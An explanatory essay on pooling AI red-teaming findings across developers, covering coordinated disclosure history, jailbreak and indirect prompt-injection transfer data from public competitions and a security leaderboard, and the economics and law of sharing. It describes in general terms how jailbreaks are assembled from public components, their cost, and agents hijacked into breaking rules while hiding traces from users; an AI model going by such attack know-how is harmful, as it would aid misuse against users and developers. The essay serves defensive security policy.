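# Shared red-teaming pools for AI developers: pooling findings across firms and paying the testers who make them

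## What is a shared red-teaming pool?

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pay people to attack their own systems as an adversary would, to find flaws before they do harm. Testing a system this way is called red teaming. In a shared red-teaming pool, several developers receive one another's findings, which are reports of flaws with enough detail for a developer to reproduce them. In fuller versions of the idea, the developers also share the testers or the money that rewards them. As of 2026, parts of such a pool exist, but a complete one does not.

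Suppose a tester finds a way past the safeguards of one company's chat model, and it also works on two rival models. She reports it only to the first company, which fixes it. The other two companies never hear of it, so their models stay open to the same attack until someone else finds it, perhaps someone who won't report it.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and found that current reporting channels encourage this outcome. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so whoever discovers a flaw has to notify every affected company. The forms also vary widely. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. More than once, researchers asked the team where to send a flaw that affected several developers,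 and the answer was often several places, each with its own requirements. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but a comparison of forms and policies would miss private exchanges, which members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit body of large AI developers, have agreed to make.

### The vocabulary

The flaw in the example is a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Transfer is the extent to which a finding made on one model also holds on others. Universality and transfer can vary independently. A jailbreak might work on every forbidden subject on one model but fail on all other models, while one that only gives help with one kind of cyberattack might work on every model. A pool of findings is worth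 having only if the findings transfer well between models.

Red teaming covers more than jailbreaks. Case studies in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describe how OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists to probe GPT-4, and how Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023. Much of that work measured what a model knows and can do. The proposals for a pool focus more on ways to bypass safeguards, though Longpre and colleagues would include any flaw that lets a system breach a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

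The remaining terms come from software security. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published channel, with rules, for reporting flaws, usually without payment. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected firms first and publishing after they have had time to fix the flaw. The embargo is the agreed period during which everyone keeps the finding from the public. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the handbook of a coordinating body at Carnegie Mellon University, reduces the process to two questions, "What should I do with this information?" and "Who else should I tell?" Participants keep asking them until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". In the example above, everyone stopped asking who else to tell too early.

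### Findings, testers and money

A pool can hold three different things, and each can exist without the others.

Firms can share findings without sharing anything else. The FMF's agreement, for example, lets members exchange information about flaws, but OpenAI and Anthropic still run separate bounty programmes with their own rules.

Developers that use the same testers do not automatically share findings. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tests models before release for many of the leading developers, so the same people attack rival products. Sharing testers is attractive because it spreads the cost and gives small companies access to good attackers they could never hire themselves.

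Money is the only one of these that developers would have little obvious reason to pool alone, though they could. Several developers could pay into one fund that rewarded every valid report, with each report going only to the company whose model it concerned. Testers would deal with a single payer, but the two forgotten companies in the example would be no better off.

So only pooled findings address the original problem directly. Shared testers and shared money affect whether anyone finds the flaw in the first place and thinks it worth the trouble of reporting.

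### How software handles a flaw that many vendors share

Software firms have faced the same problem for decades, and most proposals for AI take the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) as their model. It was founded in response to the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that began to spread on 2 November 1988 through the research networks that preceded today's internet. Gary Anthes recounts in Communications of the ACM that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Groups at MIT, Utah and Berkeley each worked out part of how the worm worked, and two computer scientists at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, spent about 72 hours helping to check and distribute fixes. They then urged the agency to set up a standing team, which started at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November.

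When DARPA (1988) announced the team that December, it explained that so many different systems were in use that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in house to respond alone. The same reason would fit AI developers quite well. William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, later said the aim was to create a venue where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

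*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* outlines the procedure that grew out of this. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor or, if necessary, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The recipients check that the report is accurate and rank it against other pending reports. Vendors then prepare a fix, and if several are involved, the coordinator helps them work on the same schedule. The parties publish information about the flaw, and users install the fix.

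The difficulty of coordinating fixes depends on why several products share the flaw. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two cases. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component, so the component's maker writes one fix and everyone else builds it in. In a horizontal supply chain, many vendors have made the same mistake separately, and each must write its own fix. CERT/CC says horizontal cases are fortunately rare, but they include some of its worst. One of them, a set of flaws in a network-management protocol in 2002, remains among the most complex cases it has coordinated. In another, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps with the same kind of security error and dealt with thousands of vendors.

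A jailbreak that transfers between separately trained models looks like a horizontal case, because each developer has to repair its own safeguards. If so, an AI pool would routinely handle cases that are exceptional for CERT/CC. But it would at least deal with far fewer parties, since few companies develop leading models.

One reason to use a central coordinator is that it reduces the number of lines of communication. If every participant talks to every other, *N* participants need (*N*² − *N*)/2 lines, which is 10 for 5 participants and 45 for 10. A coordinator who talks to each of ten firms separately needs only ten. But CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* explains that the coordinator becomes a bottleneck when a case gets busy. CERT/CC now opens a private online forum for each new flaw and invites the reporter and the vendors into it, so they can work with one another directly.

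Having more parties also makes it harder to choose the length of an embargo. Larger cases tend to take longer to fix, which argues for a long embargo. But the chance that someone leaks "grows dramatically as more parties are added", so CERT/CC advises considering a shorter embargo when many parties are involved. No embargo length satisfies both demands, and a pool of AI developers would have the same problem.

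### Where an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Most software bugs recur whenever the same input is given, but models are probabilistic, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, made this point at a workshop in October 2024. She added that the mechanism behind a harmful output is hard to identify, which makes the harm hard to mitigate.

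Flaws that appear only some of the time are hard to check. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in twenty, someone who tries it once will fail to reproduce it 95 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent after 20 tries and first exceeds 95 per cent after 59. The rate may also differ between developers' models, so a developer cannot answer "does this affect us?" with a simple yes or no. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

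A second difference, which is disputed, is how flaws can be fixed. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but a model may have no such line. CERT/CC met an extreme case of this problem when it issued a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are open to inputs crafted to make them misclassify. It could not say whom to notify, because the inventors of the method had not deployed anything and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Google holds that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines and has declined to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) contest this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims could be true, because blocking one class quickly does not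 block the others. The same essay cites research that used combinations of simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models. A jailbreak fix is therefore better thought of as making attacks harder than as preventing them entirely.

The report itself can also be dangerous. Details of a software flaw help attackers too, which is why embargoes exist, but a jailbreak report may contain a prompt that works immediately on several public services, along with samples of its output. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If the output is sexual material involving children, possessing the evidence can be a crime. Software flaws are usually published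 after the embargo ends. Because of the added risks with jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let testers describe their work in general terms at that point but keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all users at once, as CERT/CC notes of online software services generally. By contrast, a fix for Android might have to pass from Google to the phone maker to the network carrier before it reached users. Developers that release models for download give up the ability to update everyone at once.

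The contrast with software also has limits. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at CERT, told the same 2024 workshop that about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices. The existing system for handling software vulnerabilities can presumably handle those flaws too, but it is poorly suited to jailbreaks.

### Where the proposal came from

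*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed all the components of a shared red-teaming pool, but as separate recommendations. They were a community of red-teaming professionals drawn from different organisations, "bias and safety bounties" for outsiders who report problems, and a neutral third party that would collect and anonymise private accounts of AI incidents under non-disclosure agreements. Individual developers were to pilot the bounties. The report left open how a joint red team would treat proprietary information, and it warned that testers who work together may come to attack in the same way and give everyone a false sense of security.

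By 2023 developers were discussing sharing findings with each other. In the FMF's collection of case studies, Anthropic wrote that it was establishing a process for AI companies and others to report national security risks, and mitigations for them, to other relevant actors. This process was a channel between institutions and offered nothing to an outside tester who had found a jailbreak but had no contacts.

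Academic work also addressed how outsiders report problems. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc and compared it with coordinated disclosure in software. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint from inside the industry. He said that when he tested conventional software he had known whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that when he found a flaw in an AI system he wrote a paper and posted it online.

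Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports and route them to every affected party, with delayed publication for sensitive flaws. The proposal also called on developers to offer bounties and to promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith within set rules, a protection known as safe harbour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adopted the routing idea and gave examples of how parties could subscribe to reports. Meta would receive all reports tagged with the name of one of its Llama models, and a government agency would receive those tagged as relevant to cybersecurity.

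FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built in 2026, puts some of this into practice. A tester fills in one form, chooses the recipients, and can send the report to many developers, security agencies and databases at once. The system keeps no central store of reports because one would attract attackers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for considerably more in August 2026. They proposed a clearing house, a third party between testers and developers that would judge how serious each finding is, notify all affected developers at the same time under an embargo, and pay the tester from a bounty that the participating developers fund. Both men find or have found jailbreaks for a living, so they have a stake in the outcome.

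## Does a flaw found in one developer's model matter to the others?

The case for a clearing house depends on rival companies' models often sharing the same flaws. Many findings do transfer, but the rate varies greatly with which model the tester broke first and how well the other developers have defended theirs.

### Evidence from public attack competitions

The best-known early evidence is a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which found that many attacks developed automatically on openly available models also worked on commercial chatbots. Those chatbots are long obsolete, but more recent evidence comes from competitions in which the public attacks many developers' models at once for prize money.

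The security company Gray Swan AI ran a large red-teaming competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models acting as agents, which could use tools such as email on someone's behalf. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules. The organisers also tried attacks made for one model on the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, and that the least robust models were vulnerable to attacks made for almost any other model. Models from the same developer shared many weaknesses, but that matters less for a pool because one firm owns both models. A single attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 45 to 58 per cent of the forbidden behaviours on three Google models and for 33 per cent on a model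 from Cohere and another from Meta.

A second Gray Swan competition measured more closely how attacks transfer between models. It used indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 testers made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then picked 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others.

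| Model that the attack first beat | Success when rerun on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

So attacks mostly transfer from models that are harder to break to models that are easier to break. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits. An attack good enough to beat the hardest target will probably beat easier ones, whatever the reason each of them fails.

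These rates could be too high or too low. Testers could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would inflate the rates. But attacks also often failed when the team reran them on the same model where they had first succeeded. The rerun success rate was 50 per cent or more for the Claude and GPT families. Some apparent failures to transfer therefore reflect only the randomness of the models.

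It is also unclear how far results about hijacked agents carry over to jailbreaks that extract harmful help, such as help with a weapon. In the 2025 competition, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for hidden instructions. The benchmarking group MLCommons tested 39 models on jailbreaks specifically and found that all of them scored worse under attack than in its ordinary safety rating. MLCommons uses jailbreaks that are already public, so nearly all models seem vulnerable to known attacks. But different models could have failed on different attacks, so the result does not show that the same jailbreak works on every model.

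A pool would fill a gap in how the 2026 competition shared its results. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only the British and American government institutes received everything. Anthropic therefore got the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but OpenAI, Meta and Amazon did not, even though at least 44 per cent of those attacks worked on each of the other models tested.

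### When a finding stops at a well-defended model

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison that points partly the other way. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 under identical conditions. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines the components of known jailbreaks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. It also estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

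*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each. Finding an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for the other two models and estimated that finding one this way would likely cost more than $14,000. Hundreds of jailbreaks worked reliably on Gemini and Grok, but none did on the other two.

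A report of any of those hundreds of jailbreaks would therefore have been nearly useless to Anthropic and OpenAI. It might have had some value, since a jailbreak that worked on half of the requests would have missed the three-quarters threshold but still been worth fixing. FAR.AI also left some attacks out of the test and warns that skilled attackers would do better than its toolkit, finding about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

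FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. If so, Google and SpaceXAI could gain more from learning how their rivals block these attacks than from seeing more examples of them. A pool that shares only findings, without fixes, would miss much of the benefit.

The results may also weaken the case for a pool. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI says a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching. A developer that hasn't blocked attacks already on the open internet isn't obviously short of information. Google's AI division is also a party to the FMF's sharing agreement, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was still cheap to jailbreak. Developers might act on a private report with a severity rating and a deadline when they wouldn't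 act on a forum post, but the leaderboard gives no evidence of that. The leaderboard also isn't independent support for a clearing house, since Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, co-wrote the proposal for one.

### Would the other firms have found it anyway?

A finding that transfers to other firms' models still adds little if those firms were about to discover it themselves. Nobody seems to have measured well how often this happens with AI models, but two 2017 studies of software flaws reached quite different estimates.

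Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four pieces of software. At least two different parties had reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for Android and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low because the project kept poor records of duplicates. Two teams discovered its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other after it had been in the code for years, but the project credited only one of them in its records. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

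In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 secret flaws, and the code to exploit them, that a private group had collected over 14 years. They measured how often someone else found and disclosed a flaw the group held. The median rate was 5.76 per cent over a year and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, taken as one period, the rate was 40 per cent.

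Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties reported to its maker, and many people hunt for bugs with the same tools. The private group wanted flaws it could use in attacks, and may have looked in different places with different methods. Ablon and Bogart also measured only whether a secret flaw became public, so their data would miss any flaw that a second group found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on whether the US government should disclose the flaws it knows of, cautions that the collection is small and may not be typical.

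An earlier version of the study behind the higher estimate counted duplicates that Google's automated testing system produced by itself. Removing these and other errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. But the method also undercounts, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so it misses anyone who would have found the flaw later.

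The better estimate for jailbreaks probably depends on the type of jailbreak. Combinations of well-known tricks resemble the bugs that many people find with a common tool. An attack that takes a specialist weeks to develop is more like those in the private group's collection. The 2026 competition offers a hint about the second kind. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four families each came from a single tester out of 464, and the fifth came from nine. Broad attacks may therefore be hard to rediscover, though the competition lasted only about three weeks. The method also grouped attacks by wording, so it would have missed two people who phrased the same idea differently.

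Frequent rediscovery makes pooling more valuable, because criminals may also find a flaw that one firm keeps secret, but also less necessary, because other firms may find it without help. These effects don't simply cancel, since one attacker is enough to do harm, whereas every firm has to find the flaw for itself. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who searches has a 10 per cent chance of finding a given flaw this month. If 20 attackers search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, while each firm searching alone still has a 10 per cent chance.

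### How many extra fixes a pool would bring

An invented example puts transfer and rediscovery together. There are five developers, and one of them learns of a flaw. Let *p* be the chance that the finding also holds at any one of the other four. Let *r* be the chance that an affected firm would have found the flaw in time without being told, meaning before anyone misused it. The expected number of extra early fixes from sharing the finding is

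4*p*(1 − *r*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the flaw affects two other firms on average. A fifth of those firms would have found it anyway, which leaves an average of 1.6 extra fixes.

| *p* (finding holds elsewhere) | *r* (firm finds it unaided) | Extra early fixes per finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

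The gain falls in proportion to *p*, so a typical finding becomes less useful to other developers as their safeguards diverge. In the bottom row of the table, a pool would have to circulate about 30 findings to get one extra fix, and each firm would spend time checking reports that mostly didn't apply to it.

A single value of *p* hides the downhill pattern, however. Suppose two of the five developers have strong safeguards and three have weak ones, with invented chances loosely based on the 2026 competition. A finding made on a weak model holds at each of the other two weak firms with chance 0.5 and at each strong firm with chance 0.01. With *r* still at 0.2, sharing it brings (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.01) × 0.8, or about 0.8 extra fixes, nearly all at weak firms. A finding made on a strong model might hold at the other strong firm with chance 0.5 and at each weak firm with chance 0.7, so sharing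 it brings 2.6 × 0.8, or about 2.1 extra fixes. The most valuable findings to pool are those against the best-defended models, and most of the benefit goes to the weak firms, though the two strong firms also benefit from each other's findings.

The two chances are probably also related. A simple attack may work on almost every model and be easy for every firm to find, so *p* and *r* are both high and the pool adds little. For example, with *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.8, the gain is only 0.64. The pool helps most with flaws that affect many models but are hard to find. Some software data suggest that serious flaws are more often of this sort. In figures that the bounty platform Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, the rediscovery rate was 16.9 per cent for the most severe bugs, against 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two grades.

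The formula also assumes that every firm acts on what it learns. If only half of the affected firms acted on a report, the 1.6 would drop to 0.8. Given the leaderboard's easy jailbreaks from public sources, this doubt seems at least as serious as low transfer. The formula leaves out any good the pool could do even when a fix comes late.

### Attackers can go to the weakest model

Even if all five developers in the pool fix the flaw, an attacker can still try a sixth developer's model. FAR.AI itself notes that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so security across the industry depends on the weakest capable model an attacker can reach. If that model is outside the pool, the extra fixes may only move the attack to it.

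This objection applies to some harms much more than to others. A person who wants instructions for a weapon can use whichever model will give them, but someone who plants hidden instructions in an email can't choose which model the recipient's assistant runs on. If a company uses an agent built on one developer's model, fixing that model protects the company even if ten others remain open to the same attack. Each fix therefore has value of its own against agent hijacking, which is also where the best evidence of transfer comes from.

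When attackers can choose among models, the benefit of protecting one model depends a good deal on what the least guarded one can do. A badly guarded model that knows little about chemistry is a poor substitute for a well-guarded one that knows a lot. Protecting the most capable models is worthwhile to the extent that they can give dangerous help that no poorly guarded model can. Searching for a poorly guarded model also takes time, and failed attempts give developers a chance to notice. But if a model outside the pool could give the same help for a few dollars, improving the safeguards of the models inside would do little to prevent that harm.

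A pool can partly address this by admitting the developers with the weakest safeguards, who also stand to gain the most from it. That wouldn't solve the problem of open-weight models, since their developers can't patch the copies people already have. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that once a working attack circulates, unskilled users can apply it unchanged to many requests for as long as anyone keeps the model. It also describes such open-weight models as approaching the capabilities of the leading closed ones. The pool could give their developers findings before a release, while they can still train the model to resist the attacks or decide not to publish it, since a report after the release can only improve the next version.

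## Why do competing developers share findings or keep them back?

A developer that passes on a finding does some work and takes some risk, and its competitors get most of the benefit. Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up centres where firms could exchange information about computer attacks. Two models from that period predict different amounts of sharing, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what sharing does for a firm.

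### Two economic models

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, describe two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Firm 1 spends *x*₁ and loses *L*₁ if someone breaks in. If firm 2 spends *x*₂ and shares a fraction *θ*₂ of what it learns, firm 1 also benefits from *θ*₂*x*₂. With *P* as the chance of a break-in, firm 1 picks the spending that minimises its expected total cost,

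*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂)*L*₁ + *x*₁.

In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge is as good as a dollar of the firm's own spending, so each firm cuts its spending by the value of what it receives. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns with the other. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives the equivalent of $3.3 million, which leaves it as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

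In other cases, sharing can make a firm either more or less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off because the saving outweighs the extra risk. This is less reassuring for AI, since much of the harm from a jailbreak would fall on people outside the firm. *L* counts only the firm's own losses, so a developer could sensibly accept a slightly higher risk to other people.

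All of this assumes that someone enforces the sharing. When the firms choose for themselves, Gordon and colleagues predict that they will share nothing, even though sharing is free in the model and neither firm profits from the other's break-ins. This is because a firm that receives more help does less research of its own, so by sharing, firm 1 reduces what it can later learn from firm 2.

That reason disappears if firm 2 wasn't going to share anything anyway, because in the paper's equations a firm loses nothing by sharing when its rival shares nothing. A developer with strong safeguards is close to this position, since attacks found on weaker models rarely work against its own. Under the paper's equations, it therefore has little reason to withhold its findings, but also little to gain from its rivals' findings.

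The paper also derives a charge that would correct the firms' incentives. Each firm would pay for the losses the other actually suffers, and would receive a fixed subsidy equal to the other's expected losses if both behaved ideally. Each firm would then want to minimise the total cost to both. But whoever ran the scheme would need to know each member's possible losses and how its spending affected its risk, which seems infeasible for jailbreaks.

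Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, get a more hopeful result by accounting for customers. Their two firms sell competing products, and customers buy more from a firm when they know it is learning from its rival's experience. But a firm that shares also risks "leakage costs", the sales it loses if word of its own flaws gets out. In this model, when one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more and investing more in security, whereas the firms in the earlier model cut back. The two firms end up sharing some information but never all of it.

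In this model, firms share findings only if a rival's sharing raises their own sales, which depends on customers noticing the sharing. A confidential exchange between AI developers can't do much for customers' confidence if customers never hear what it achieved.

Leaks can also harm firms that share their findings. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed its reports of flaws to third parties, including possible competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

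### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows the basic problem. Two developers, A and B, each have one finding that the other needs. Sharing a finding lowers the sender's payoff by 1, to account for staff time and the risks of a leak and of revealing how the sender's safeguards work. It raises the receiver's payoff by 3.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
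| A withholds | A gets 3, B gets −1 | both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it withholds, and the same is true for B. So neither shares, and both get 0 when they could have had 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that an accident at one developer would also make the other lose 1.5, perhaps because the public and governments react against the whole industry, and that sharing the finding prevents the accident. A developer that shares still loses 1 but avoids losing 1.5, so it gains 0.5 whatever the other does. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when neither shares and both accidents happen.

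| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | both get 3.5 | A gets 0.5, B gets 3 |
| A withholds | A gets 3, B gets 0.5 | both get 0 |

Sharing a finding does not always prevent an accident. If it does so with probability *q*, sharing is worthwhile for the sender only when 1.5*q* is more than 1, so *q* must exceed two-thirds. For a single finding, *q* is usually far smaller, because the rival's model must have the flaw, the rival must have missed it, someone must be about to exploit it, and the rival must act on the warning. If the chances of these were 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, *q* would be 0.02, and sharing would be worthwhile only if the sender's loss from the accident were more than 50 times its loss from sharing.

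A developer could well benefit from sharing a finding that helps a rival prevent a disaster. Writing up the finding might take a few days, while a mass-casualty attack planned with a chatbot could bring rules that cost every developer a fortune. The developer is much less likely to benefit from sharing a flaw that would merely embarrass the rival.

A firm can also gain from a rival's accident if the rival's customers switch to it. Gordon and colleagues leave this gain out to keep their model simple, but they note that it would by itself give a firm a reason not to share. Developers should therefore be most willing to share findings about failures that could lead to catastrophe, and least willing to share findings about ordinary failures that would send a rival's customers their way.

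### How a pool could change the numbers

Rivals that expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to cooperate than the first table shows. Suppose the two developers play that game repeatedly, and each shares as long as the other has always done so. Let *δ* be the chance that another round follows. Sharing is worth 2/(1 − *δ*) on average. A developer that withholds gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so sharing is at least as good when *δ* is one-third or more.

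The catch is that nobody can see a finding that a rival has kept to itself. If a developer always withholds and the other notices with probability *m* in each round, the condition for sharing becomes

*δ*(1 + 2*m*) ≥ 1.

When *δ* is 0.9, *m* only has to be about 0.06, so even weak monitoring would be enough if the developers trade findings often. When *δ* is 0.5, *m* has to be 0.5. A clearing house could provide some monitoring. For example, if an outsider reported a flaw that one member had already fixed in its own model, the clearing house could ask that member when it found the flaw and why it told nobody.

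Reciprocity works less well when one developer's safeguards are much better than the other's. At these prices, a developer that gives away a finding every round needs to get a useful one back in at least a third of rounds. Judging by FAR.AI's leaderboard, Anthropic and OpenAI would get little from a straight swap with Google or SpaceXAI. They would need another reason to share, such as fear of a rival's accident, or payment.

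Anonymity makes sharing less risky, because a leak does less damage if nobody can tell whose flaw it was. But it also weakens reciprocity, since members can't reward a contributor they can't identify. A clearing house could address this by keeping a private count of what each member contributes and telling the others only the totals. Anonymity would offer little protection in a small group anyway, because a detailed report about a flaw in Claude probably came from Anthropic.

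The order in which firms join may matter too. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when one commits first and the other follows than when both decide at the same time. A pool might receive more findings if one leading developer publicly promised to contribute before the others signed.

Letting outside testers report directly to the clearing house would make the biggest difference. Testers don't compete with developers, so they lose no customers when a developer fixes a flaw. Their reports would reach every affected firm, whether or not the first firm to learn of the flaw would have shared it. The prisoner's dilemma would then apply only to findings that developers make in-house or buy under contracts that forbid the tester to tell anyone else.

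### Written records and negligence

The cost of 1 in the game also includes legal risk. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

One worry is that a shared finding could become evidence against the developer that receives it. Someone who sues a developer for negligence in the United States has to show, among other things, that it failed to take reasonable care. A dated report in the developer's files describing the jailbreak that later caused harm would help to show that the developer knew of the danger and did nothing. A cautious lawyer might prefer that the firm never receive such a report, or that its staff discuss findings by telephone rather than in writing.

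Ignorance is a limited defence, because courts can also ask what a careful firm should have known. A developer that declined to join a pool its competitors used might have trouble explaining why. A log of prompt, sensible fixes can also help a developer's defence by showing that it took care. The legal risk is greatest for a developer that receives many reports and acts on few, and arguably the law ought to put pressure on that developer.

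A pool could accidentally make the problem worse. If every report arrived marked "critical", a developer would build up a file of apparently urgent warnings, including many that didn't apply to its models. A safer pool would record whether the recipient could reproduce the flaw and why it did or didn't act. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also warns in its brief that firms will limit what they share if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report an incident to regulators. The FMF told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

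### Antitrust

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and exchanges of information about prices or business plans can be evidence of an unlawful agreement. Sharing a jailbreak seems harmless by comparison, since knowing how someone got past a rival's safeguards reveals almost nothing about what the rival will charge. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

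In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share information partly because sharing weakens price competition. It helps a rival sell more, so the rival can raise its prices, and the first firm can then raise its own. This is also why firms in the model share more when their products are close substitutes, as the leading chatbots arguably are. Some of the benefit to the firms therefore comes from customers paying more. Nothing suggests that AI developers share jailbreaks for this reason, but the model shows why a regulator might question the motives behind some exchanges between rivals.

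Some features of a pool carry more antitrust risk than the findings themselves:

- A report on an unreleased model could reveal when its developer plans to launch it.
- Developers that jointly set the reward for a finding are buyers agreeing on what to pay for labour.
- A pool that gave its members valuable warnings but shut out a smaller competitor could face a complaint about exclusion.

A clearing house could reduce these risks by removing commercial details from reports, setting rewards itself and admitting any developer that meets published conditions.

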